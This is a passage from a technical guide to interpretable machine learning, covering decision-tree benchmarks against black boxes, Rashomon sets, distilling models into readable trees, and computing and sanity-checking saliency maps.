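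The ranking was clearer for numerical outcomes. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, led, and trees were not near the top. Trees fell further behind when the test cases had outcomes in a range missing from training. This is unsurprising because a leaf ordinarily predicts an average of the training outcomes that reached it, so it cannot predict a value beyond the range seen in training.

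In the benchmark, GOSDT took roughly 100 times as long to train as a standard greedy tree, but it produced trees with far fewer nodes and similar predictive performance. The greedy trees performed slightly better, possibly because they could have up to six levels and used more nodes. Because of this size difference, the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that optimal trees are more accurate on average.

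All sixteen methods in the benchmark were interpretable, so it cannot show how much accuracy any of them loses against a black box. Billa and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, that evaluation concentrated on additive models, the family that includes explainable boosting machines, so it is weaker evidence about trees.

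*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) compares ordinary decision trees with black boxes on seven datasets. It scores them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, macro F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds, then averages over the classes.

| Dataset | Rows | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Tree minus XGBoost |
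|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (customers leaving) | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 | −0.015 |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 | −0.028 |
| Spambase (spam emails) | 4,601 | 0.915 | 0.947 | 0.957 | −0.042 |
| Car | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 | −0.042 |
| Credit_g | 1,000 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 | −0.071 |
| Covertype (type of forest) | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 | −0.098 |
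| Gesture (phases of a gesture) | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 | −0.190 |

The loss from using a decision tree is small for customer churn and very large for gestures. It also depends on which model the tree is compared with. On the Car and Covertype data, the tree scores higher than the random forest, so someone who had tried only a random forest would have concluded that using the tree involved no loss.

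The table's macro F1 scores cannbe converted into errors per thousand, and they varied between test rounds by a standard deviation of up to 0.032, more than the whole loss on two of the datasets. Elhadri and colleagues were also promoting their own method, so they had little reason to get the most out of the trees. An optimal tree might have narrowed some of the gaps.

### The dispute over accuracy and interpretability

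Rudin calls it a "myth" that more interpretability necessarily means less accuracy. She criticises a diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, showing accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram was a fictional illustration. She considers such a smooth trade-off atypical for data with meaningful features, and thinks that belief in it has stopped many researchers from trying to build an interpretable model.

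The argument is strongest for high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that the field grew up around tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a single error matters little. When the stakes are high, one error may be too many, so people need to see a model's reasoning and catch its mistakes. The paper's example is the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. The paper recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

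*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners are reluctant to give up accuracy and prefer to explain a black box afterwards. The gesture data show that this reluctance can be justified, at least for a single tree. A hospital that found an accuracy gap of that size between two diagnostic models would have good reason to reject the readable one.

But a poor tree is weak evidence against Rudin's claim, which covers every kind of interpretable model, because another interpretable model may do much better on the same data. On the Credit_g data, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, scored 0.701, only 0.015 below XGBoost, while the tree scored 0.071 below XGBoost. On churn, the tree did better, scoring 0.735 against 0.601 for logistic regression.

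The dispute also depends on what counts as interpretable. *The Price of Interpretability* notes that the concept is hard to define and even harder to quantify, which makes it easy to claim success. Elhadri and colleagues built a neural network whose predictions are weighted sums of learned features, and they attach a short rule to each feature where they can find one. It scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost as high as XGBoost, and they call it fully interpretable. But the average prediction uses 32 active features on the gesture data and 115 on the forest data. Few people could follow that many rules at once, and some of the features have no rule.

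Failing to find a good readable model doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin and colleagues write that simple yet accurate models exist for a great many real datasets, but someone still has to find one for each dataset, and the black boxes it will be compared with have improved since 2018. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between people who expect a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and people who think such a trade-off is uncommon in practice. For a practitioner with a table of meaningful features, a few days of testing will usually give a better answer than either general position. When the decision is important, Rudin's argument is a good reason to do that testing before choosing a black box, and to include additive models as well as trees.

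### Many good trees, many stories

A tree that passes the test is usually one of many that would have passed. The set of all models whose objective is within a chosen tolerance of the best one is called a Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that this set can contain more than 10¹² trees, even with only ten features and four levels of tests. The set can be smaller when the trees are very small. Babbar and colleagues' search found 528 trees on a dataset of home-equity loans, with λ at 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.01.

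Some of these trees express the same rule but test the features in a different order. The loan tree above tests income first, but a tree that tests missed payments first can make identical predictions. Both trees give a loan to an applicant who earns 55 and has never missed a payment, but the reason is high income in the first tree and a clean payment record in the second.

Other trees differ in substance. Two columns may carry much of the same information, as income and rent often do, so a tree can use either one. Outcomes also depend partly on chance, so no tree can predict them perfectly, and many different ways of dividing the cases have similar error rates. Having many good trees probably helps SPLIT, because a search that skips most of the possibilities is then more likely to find one.

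When several trees perform almost equally well, an explanation based on any one of them is unstable. If a few training cases change, a different tree may perform slightly better, with another feature at the top. The path through the tree in use is still an exact account of how that tree decides. But the practitioner cannot infer that the feature at the top is the most important cause of default, or that a feature missing from the tree is irrelevant. Near-equal trees can also disagree about individuals, in which case someone's loan may depend on an arbitrary choice between models.

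One check is to retrain the tree on random resamples of the data and see which tests recur. A more thorough check is to measure each feature's importance across the whole set of good trees. Arslan and colleagues make this more practical with an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst, so a user who stops after, say, a thousand trees has the best thousand. The algorithm ran up to 100 times faster than the previous method.

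Having several good trees to choose from can also be useful. If two trees are equally accurate, a lender can use the one that treats groups more equally or avoids a feature that applicants could easily manipulate. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to patients in intensive care. Its trees place high-risk groups near the top, so they need fewer tests to identify the patients most likely to die. The algorithm returns all the near-optimal trees of this kind, so doctors can compare many at once instead of criticising one and waiting for the modeller to produce another.

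### Why trees fail on raw pixels

Rudin's claim about the trade-off concerns data with meaningful features, and a single pixel is not a meaningful feature. If a dog in a photograph moves slightly to the left, many pixel values change but the correct label stays the same. A tree would need separate branches for the many positions, sizes and lighting conditions in which a dog can appear.

There are never enough photographs to learn all those branches. Each test divides the training cases, so if every test split them evenly, a million photographs would be down to about one per branch after twenty tests. Those twenty tests would use at most twenty of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph. A greedy algorithm would also struggle because an ear or an eye is a pattern across many pixels, each of which is almost uninformative alone, like the valves in the earlier example. An optimal algorithm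 looks for combinations, but an exhaustive search is infeasible with tens of thousands of features.

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, avoid much of this by applying the same detector at every position. A tree that uses measurements of the image instead of raw pixels avoids these problems too, but it explains only how the measurements lead to the decision. If a network produced the measurements, that step remains unexplained.

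## Distilling a model into a readable student

If a practitioner's decision tree is too inaccurate, or they have to keep the black box, they can still train a readable student model on the black box's outputs. A student that will replace the black box needs to be accurate, so it helps if it disagrees wherever the black box is wrong. But if the student is a surrogate, meaning it will be used to explain the black box, it needs fidelity and has to reproduce the black box's mistakes as well. For example, if a lender's model wrongly refuses an applicant and the surrogate approves her, the surrogate can't be used to explain the refusal, even though its decision is correct.

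Much of the research on distillation involves training one large neural network to imitate another. This kind of student does not make the teacher easier to understand, but the research shows how closely a student is likely to match its teacher.

### From choosing inputs to measuring agreement

Distillation starts with a set of inputs, which don't need labels because the teacher supplies them. Frosst and Hinton point out that a large unlabelled set especially helps trees, because each test splits the cases and the lower tests would otherwise be based on very few. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm creates extra inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to a leaf, then uses the teacher to label them.

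The student's training inputs should resemble the cases it will have to handle or explain. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. Adding noise or unrelated images to the student's inputs lowered both its accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. In another experiment, they trained the teacher on half of the photographs. Students distilled on the other half agreed with the teacher more often than students distilled on the same half, but were less accurate. A surrogate should therefore probably learn from inputs the teacher did not see in training.

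The practitioner then runs the teacher on every input and records either its top answer (a hard label) or its probabilities for all the classes (a soft label). The smallest probabilities in a soft label are often too small to affect the student. Hinton and colleagues' remedy was to soften them with a temperature, T. A network computes a raw score, or logit, z for each class and converts the logits into probabilities:

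qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, give an example in which the teacher's top answer is "dog". The last row below adds the probabilities at T = 4 to their example.

| | Dog | Cat | Cow | Car |
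|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 0.619 | 0.357 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

At a temperature of T = 4, the student can learn that the picture looks more like a cow than a car. Someone who receives only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

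A teacher's soft labels for the cases it trained on are often nearly hard, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Rectified Decision Trees* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by dividing the training data into parts and labelling each part with a teacher trained on the others. This suits a student that will replace its teacher, but it is less suitable for a surrogate, because the labels come from several newly trained teachers and not from the model in use.

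The student learns by minimising a loss, which can combine two aims:

L = α · L_outcomes + (1 − α) · L_teacher

L_teacher = −T² · Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

Here p and q are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student. L_outcomes penalises the student for giving the true outcome a low probability, and α sets how much the true outcomes count. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Stanton and colleagues set α to 0 because they were studying fidelity. The same setting suits a surrogate, since training on true outcomes would make it less likely to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A replacement can benefit from both terms.

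Gradient descent can minimise this loss for a neural network but not for an ordinary tree, because a tiny change to a tree's threshold usually leaves every output unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their tree to predict the teacher's logits. They chose the tests that most reduced the squared error, stored the average logits at each leaf and converted them into probabilities at the end. *Rectified Decision Trees* instead changes the impurity score, replacing the share of cases in a class with the teacher's average probability for that class. If the teacher gives two loan applicants default probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the group counts as 75% defaulters, whereas with hard labels it would count as 100%.

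Finally, the practitioner runs both models on fresh inputs and counts how often their top answers match. A high match rate may have little to do with distillation, because two accurate models agree wherever both are right. Stanton and colleagues note that two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases. They therefore distilled a second student from a different teacher, and it often agreed with the first teacher almost as well as the first student did. For a readable surrogate, a simpler comparison is to train a tree of the same size on the true outcomes alone. If that tree agrees with the black box on 93% of cases and the surrogate agrees on 94%, the surrogate has learned little specific to the black box.

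### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree sends each case either left or right. In Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree, each test gives a probability of going right:

p(x) = σ(β(x · w + b))

The input x is the list of pixel values, w holds a learned weight for each pixel, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β moves the test's probability closer to 0 or 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The output changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use the derivative to adjust the whole tree at once instead of one test at a time.

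During training, some tests sent almost every case down the same branch and stopped learning, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for using the two branches unevenly. They made the penalty weaker further down the tree.

To classify an image, the tree uses the leaf with the highest path probability, and the tests on the path to that leaf are the explanation. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have involved every test in the tree (up to 255 at a depth of eight) instead of the eight on one path.

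Frosst and Hinton tested a tree of this depth on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained the distilled version on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions.

| Model | Accuracy on MNIST | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree trained on the data alone | 94.45% | 56 |
| Soft tree distilled from the network | 96.76% | 32 |
| Teacher network | 99.21% | 8 |

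Distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. Gains on other datasets were similar in size. On Connect-4, where the task is to predict the winner of a board game from a position, accuracy rose from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a table of measurements of printed letters, it rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the teacher, a group of networks.

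Frosst and Hinton reported the tree's accuracy but not how often it agreed with its teacher network. The two models' accuracies still limit what that agreement could have been. On the digits, the tree and the network must have agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images, so the tree would also have been a fairly faithful surrogate. On the letters, they must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the test cases.

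By displaying the Connect-4 tree's weights as a picture, Frosst and Hinton could see that its top test separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. But *Rectified Decision Trees* argues that a soft tree is closer to a tree-shaped neural network and much less interpretable than a standard tree, because its path is probabilistic.

### Ordinary trees of limited depth

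Liu and colleagues used the same two tasks to test ordinary trees, which are easier to read. They limited the depth to ten because they considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to understand. The table compares each distilled tree with the better of two trees trained directly on the data. The teacher's accuracy was 99.25% on MNIST and 86.62% on Connect-4.

| Maximum depth | MNIST, distilled | MNIST, direct | Connect-4, distilled | Connect-4, direct |
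|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.19% | 68.49% | 69.43% | 68.35% |
| 7 | 76.85% | 75.34% | 69.99% | 69.19% |
| 8 | 81.25% | 80.07% | 70.70% | 67.50% |
| 9 | 85.12% | 83.04% | 72.30% | 69.74% |
| 10 | 86.55% | 84.50% | 73.42% | 70.44% |

The distilled tree was more accurate than the direct tree in all ten comparisons, by between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since the direct tree for Connect-4 lost 1.7 points of accuracy when its depth rose from seven to eight. With no depth limit, the gains shrank to 0.9 points on MNIST and 1.5 on Connect-4. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the direct trees growing much deeper.

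None of these trees would be a good replacement or surrogate. On Connect-4, always predicting a win for the first player is right 65.83% of the time, so the best tree was only 7.6 points better than a rule that ignores the board. On MNIST, the deepest tree must have disagreed with its teacher on at least 12.7% of the images, and it could have up to 1,024 leaves.

The soft tree was 96.76% accurate at a depth of eight, compared with 81.25% for the ordinary tree. Much of this difference comes from the tests they use. The ordinary tree checks one pixel per test, so eight tests examine at most eight pixels, while every test in the soft tree weighs all the pixels. Distillation gave the ordinary tree better labels, but each test still relied on a single pixel, which carries little information.

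### Where the disagreements fall

An average can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose that a lender's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants and that a surrogate agrees with it on 95% of cases. That leaves 50 disagreements, and all of them could be among the refusals:

| | Surrogate approves | Surrogate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Model refuses 100 | 50 | 50 |

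The surrogate matches the model on every approval but on only half of the 100 refusals, and the refused applicants are the ones to whom the lender owes a reason. Few approved applicants will ask for an explanation. If the same 50 disagreements had been spread evenly over all the applicants, only five would have affected people whom the model refused.

The overall figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a surrogate that approved everyone would agree with the model on 90% of these cases without explaining anything.

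The lender should therefore report agreement separately for refusals, approvals and any group of applicants whose treatment it wants to explain. This takes more data than reporting an overall average. With 100 refusals and 50% agreement, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. If agreement among refusals is too low, the lender can query the model on more applications like the refused ones and give those cases more weight when training the surrogate.

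Even when the surrogate also refuses an application, the lender should test the surrogate's reasons on the model. If one reason is an income below 38,000 euros, the lender can raise the income in that application to 39,000 and run the model again. If the model still refuses, that increase alone would not have helped the applicant, whatever the surrogate suggests.

### Fidelity without the predictive gain

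High fidelity can also mislead someone who wants to know why a black box predicts so well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network and a linear model on the same data to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. The measure was R², the share of the variation a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score.

The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and the linear model trained on the data scored 0.78. The surrogate reproduced most of what the network did but missed the part that made the network better than a linear model.

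The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. A linear surrogate can score below the best linear fit to the data only to the extent that the network's own errors follow a linear pattern. Unless differences between the training and test data explain part of it, a drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that a linear pattern accounted for about 85% of the network's squared error, and a network should learn such a pattern easily.

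Another of Eshbaugh's experiments used Californian house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range but only 0.29 in the tenth with the lowest incomes, so anyone relying on the middle-range score would have trusted the surrogate too much there. In the tenth with the highest incomes, the network's price predictions became less accurate than the surrogate's, but fidelity stayed at about 0.65 and so did not reveal that the network had become unreliable.

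Someone who wants a replacement should therefore compare the distilled student with the same kind of model trained directly on the data, as Liu and colleagues did. Fidelity alone would not show whether the directly trained model is better.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

More data and longer training do not guarantee that a student will closely match its teacher, even when it could in principle copy the teacher perfectly. Stanton and colleagues showed this using student and teacher networks with the same architecture. In an easy case, they trained a small teacher on only 200 handwritten digits and distilled it on up to several hundred thousand images. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of the test images. With a larger network and photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images. The best result on those photographs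 was 86%, from a student that combined five networks.

They then looked for the cause. Making the student larger hardly helped, and students often failed to match the teacher even on the inputs used for distillation. In one test, agreement on those inputs was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. When the student started from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones, agreement reached nearly 100% once the teacher's share was 37.5%, but not at 25% or less. A near-perfect match was therefore possible, but training could not reach it from an ordinary starting point.

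These students were networks, so the percentages do not carry over to trees. A soft tree is also trained by gradient descent and could get stuck in the same way. If an ordinary tree fails, the more likely reason is that it has too few leaves to copy the teacher.

A student's gain in accuracy is not a reliable measure of how closely it agrees with its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more accuracy on small datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. But for language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance.

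### Probabilistic guarantees

Some algorithms come with a guarantee of fidelity. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, use a framework known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, ε, and a tolerated risk that the guarantee fails, δ. The algorithm queries the black box on m random inputs and grows a tree that disagrees with it on at most k of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's fidelity over all inputs drawn in the same way is at least 1 − ε, provided that m is at least k/ε and

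m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1 − k) / δ) + k] + k

|H| is the number of different trees that the algorithm could return. A larger choice of trees makes it more likely that a bad one fits the sample by luck, so the algorithm needs more queries.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this to four language models that fill in a blank in a sentence. Each sentence gave a period of birth, a place and an occupation, and the tree predicted whether the model would fill the blank with "she" or "he". For trees with three tests, they put |H| at 3²², about 31 billion. With ε at 0.2, δ at 0.1 and k at 10, the formula gives 277 queries. Most of the rules in the trees concerned occupations, and the most frequent one linked nurses with "she". Restricting the question in this way let a very small tree describe one aspect of a large language model.

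The guarantee had little practical value here, because the template allowed only 360 different sentences. Querying the model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity of any tree. For the largest trees and values of k, the formula required up to 546 queries, more than the number of sentences.

The guarantee also assumes that some tree in H matches the black box perfectly, and practitioners seldom know whether one does. They can avoid this assumption by testing the finished tree on fresh random inputs. If the tree agrees with the black box on 950 out of 1,000, the 95% interval for its fidelity is about 93.6% to 96.4%, regardless of the black box's internal structure.

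Both approaches cover only average agreement over the inputs. With ε at 0.2, the guarantee would allow the student to disagree with the model on 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, which could include every refusal.

### Converting a forest into one tree exactly

If the teacher is made of trees, a student can match it on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) does this by converting a random forest, whose trees vote on each case, into a single tree. The forest's thresholds divide the input space into box-shaped cells, and the forest's output is the same throughout each cell. The algorithm searches for the smallest tree that matches the forest's output in every cell.

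The number of cells grows quickly, and ten thresholds on each of eight features already give 11⁸, or about 214 million. The algorithm avoids examining them all by solving smaller regions first, storing the results and ruling out tests that cannot lead to a smaller tree. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and in the experiments the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

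Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, after reducing every numerical feature to ten levels. The table shows the average number of leaves. They made the pruned trees from the exact trees of lowest depth.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree, lowest depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
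| COMPAS (rearrest) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

Unlike an ordinary surrogate, an exact tree always gives the same decision as the forest, so a path that ends in a refusal states conditions under which the forest refuses every applicant. On the credit data, the exact tree had about 39 leaves and its longest path had eight or nine tests, which a loan officer could follow. The breast cancer tree had 890 leaves, too many for anyone to take in, though a person could still follow a single path.

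Many of those leaves cover combinations of features that no training case had, some of which are impossible, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues pruned every test that had training cases on only one side. This reduced the average to 32.8 leaves and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.803 against 0.804. But a pruned tree can disagree with the forest on a new case unlike any in the training data, and such cases may need an explanation most.

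Finding the exactly matching tree with the fewest leaves took four minutes on average and 23 minutes for the breast cancer dataset. A faster version still matches the forest exactly but does not search for the smallest tree. It took less than a second on average for these six datasets, and its trees had about 20% more leaves than the smallest possible. However, the forests tested were small, while forests in practice often contain hundreds of deeper trees.

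Vidal and colleagues consider an exact match typically out of reach for neural networks, which are highly non-linear. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) include compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that exact optimisation can now address. They report that some solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. These speedups make exact conversion more practical, but a large exact tree is still hard to read.

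### Distilling a policy into a tree that can be verified

A policy is a model that chooses an action at every step of a task, such as steering a simulated car. The simplest way to distil one is to record the situations the teacher meets and the actions it takes, then train a tree to copy those actions. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail. One wrong action may take the tree into a situation the teacher never met, where the tree has learned nothing useful and is likely to make further mistakes.

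If the tree makes mistakes in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher meets, its total loss over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the maximum loss per step is 1 and ε is 1%. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra loss would be at most 1. The bound is 100, so it doesn't rule out failure at every step. A tree can therefore match its teacher in 99% of recorded situations and still perform very badly.

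The VIPER algorithm addresses this by putting the tree in control, recording the situations it reaches and adding the teacher's action in each to the training data. It repeats this several times and gives more weight to situations where a wrong action has worse consequences. Li and colleagues object that the new data can include situations the teacher would never reach, and that these still shape the tree. The objection matters more for a surrogate, which should describe the teacher's behaviour, than for a replacement, which has to recover from its own mistakes.

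Li and colleagues' own method uses only recordings of the teacher. It penalises each action by how much future reward it is expected to lose compared with the teacher's usual behaviour, so harmless differences count less than disastrous ones. Because this objective tends to need a large tree, a second version adds a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the teacher. They report that their trees earned more reward than simple copies and behaved more like the teacher in tests that included control tasks, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator.

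They also favour trees because trees are easier to verify than networks. Each leaf of an ordinary tree assigns one action to every situation that meets a fixed list of conditions, so a program can check the leaves one by one. The program could, for example, search for a leaf that can make a simulated car accelerate when an obstacle is less than ten metres ahead. If it finds none, the tree will never make the car accelerate in that situation, even with inputs unlike any in training. Proving that the car never hits anything is harder, because that also requires a model of how the car and its surroundings move.

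Such a proof covers only the tree. If the network drives the car and the tree is used only to explain the network's decisions, the network could still accelerate towards an obstacle when the two disagree.

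## Making and checking a saliency map

To explain one output of an image network, a practitioner can compute a saliency map without replacing or imitating the network. Different methods can produce different maps for the same photograph. A map can also look convincing even when it has little to do with what the network learned, so the practitioner should check the method before showing its maps to anyone.

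### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the plain gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map gives that pixel the value

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as a pixel becomes slightly brighter. It can be zero even for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

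Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, which is an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, a baseline of 0 gives a path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions still add up to the difference in scores, and using more points if they don't.

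Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each channel k in that layer produces a grid of activations, Aᵏ, which shows where in the image its detector responded. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over the Z cells of the grid to get a weight for the channel. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative total to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

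Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose a channel that detects ears has a weight of 0.5 for the class "dog" and a channel that detects wheels has a weight of −0.3. A cell with an ear activation of 2 and a wheel activation of 1 scores 0.7. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 scores −0.9, so the map shows 0 there. The software then stretches the grid over the photograph. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the map is too coarse to outline anything small.

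Masking methods need only queries, not derivatives. The simplest one covers each patch of the image in turn and records how far the score falls:

maskᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x with patch i covered)

Covering one patch at a time misses patches that can substitute for each other. If a photograph shows two dogs and either is enough for a high score, covering one barely changes the score, so both appear unimportant. Other methods alter several patches at once. LIME, which Galinkin (2022) reviews in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP, which adds features in different orders, would divide the credit equally between the two dogs.

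### How the baseline changes the map

Suppose that a network recognises eyes by the contrast between a dark pupil and the white around it. In the simplest version, the score is x₂ − x₁, where x₁ is a pixel in the pupil and x₂ is a pixel in the white. Black is 0 and white is 1, so an eye with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 scores 1. Integrated gradients give three different maps for three plain backgrounds:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution to the pupil | Attribution to the white |
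|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row is correct and adds up to 1, but someone who saw only the map from the black baseline would conclude that the pupil doesn't matter. This happens because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline, so a black pixel can never receive credit with a black baseline. That is a serious limitation for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung can show up as a dark area.

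Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal. A score near zero is not enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its "elephant" score became zero. If that photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the map could contain traces of the microscope. Black images and random noise both meet the two conditions. Black may give cleaner edges, but a cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate. All three baselines in the table would meet both conditions, so a practitioner should compute the map with at least two baselines and be wary of any area that appears with only one.

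Masking methods have the same problem, since the colour of the patch that covers part of the image acts as a baseline. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM don't use a baseline.

### Why this class and not another

Readers often have an alternative class in mind when they ask for an explanation. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from contrastive questions such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and questions about a class from questions about a group, such as "Why dog?". A map that highlights fur texture may help explain why the network predicted one breed rather than another, but be irrelevant to why it predicted "dog" rather than "cat".

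Methods that use derivatives can answer a contrastive question, such as "why husky rather than shih-tzu?", directly by replacing the class score with the difference between the two scores. Suppose that brightening one patch raises both the husky and shih-tzu scores by 3, while brightening a second patch raises the husky score by 2 and lowers the shih-tzu score by 1. The ordinary husky map gives the patches values of 3 and 2, while the contrastive map gives them 0 and 3 because the first patch raises both scores equally. Using the ordinary map to answer the contrastive question would therefore emphasise the wrong patch.

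### Randomising the weights

The first check is whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, from the output layer towards the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on a large collection of photographs, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

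The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, so it failed. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

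The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if they ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs kept, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline the map partly reproduces the picture. For a white digit on black, for example, the background scores zero whatever the weights are.

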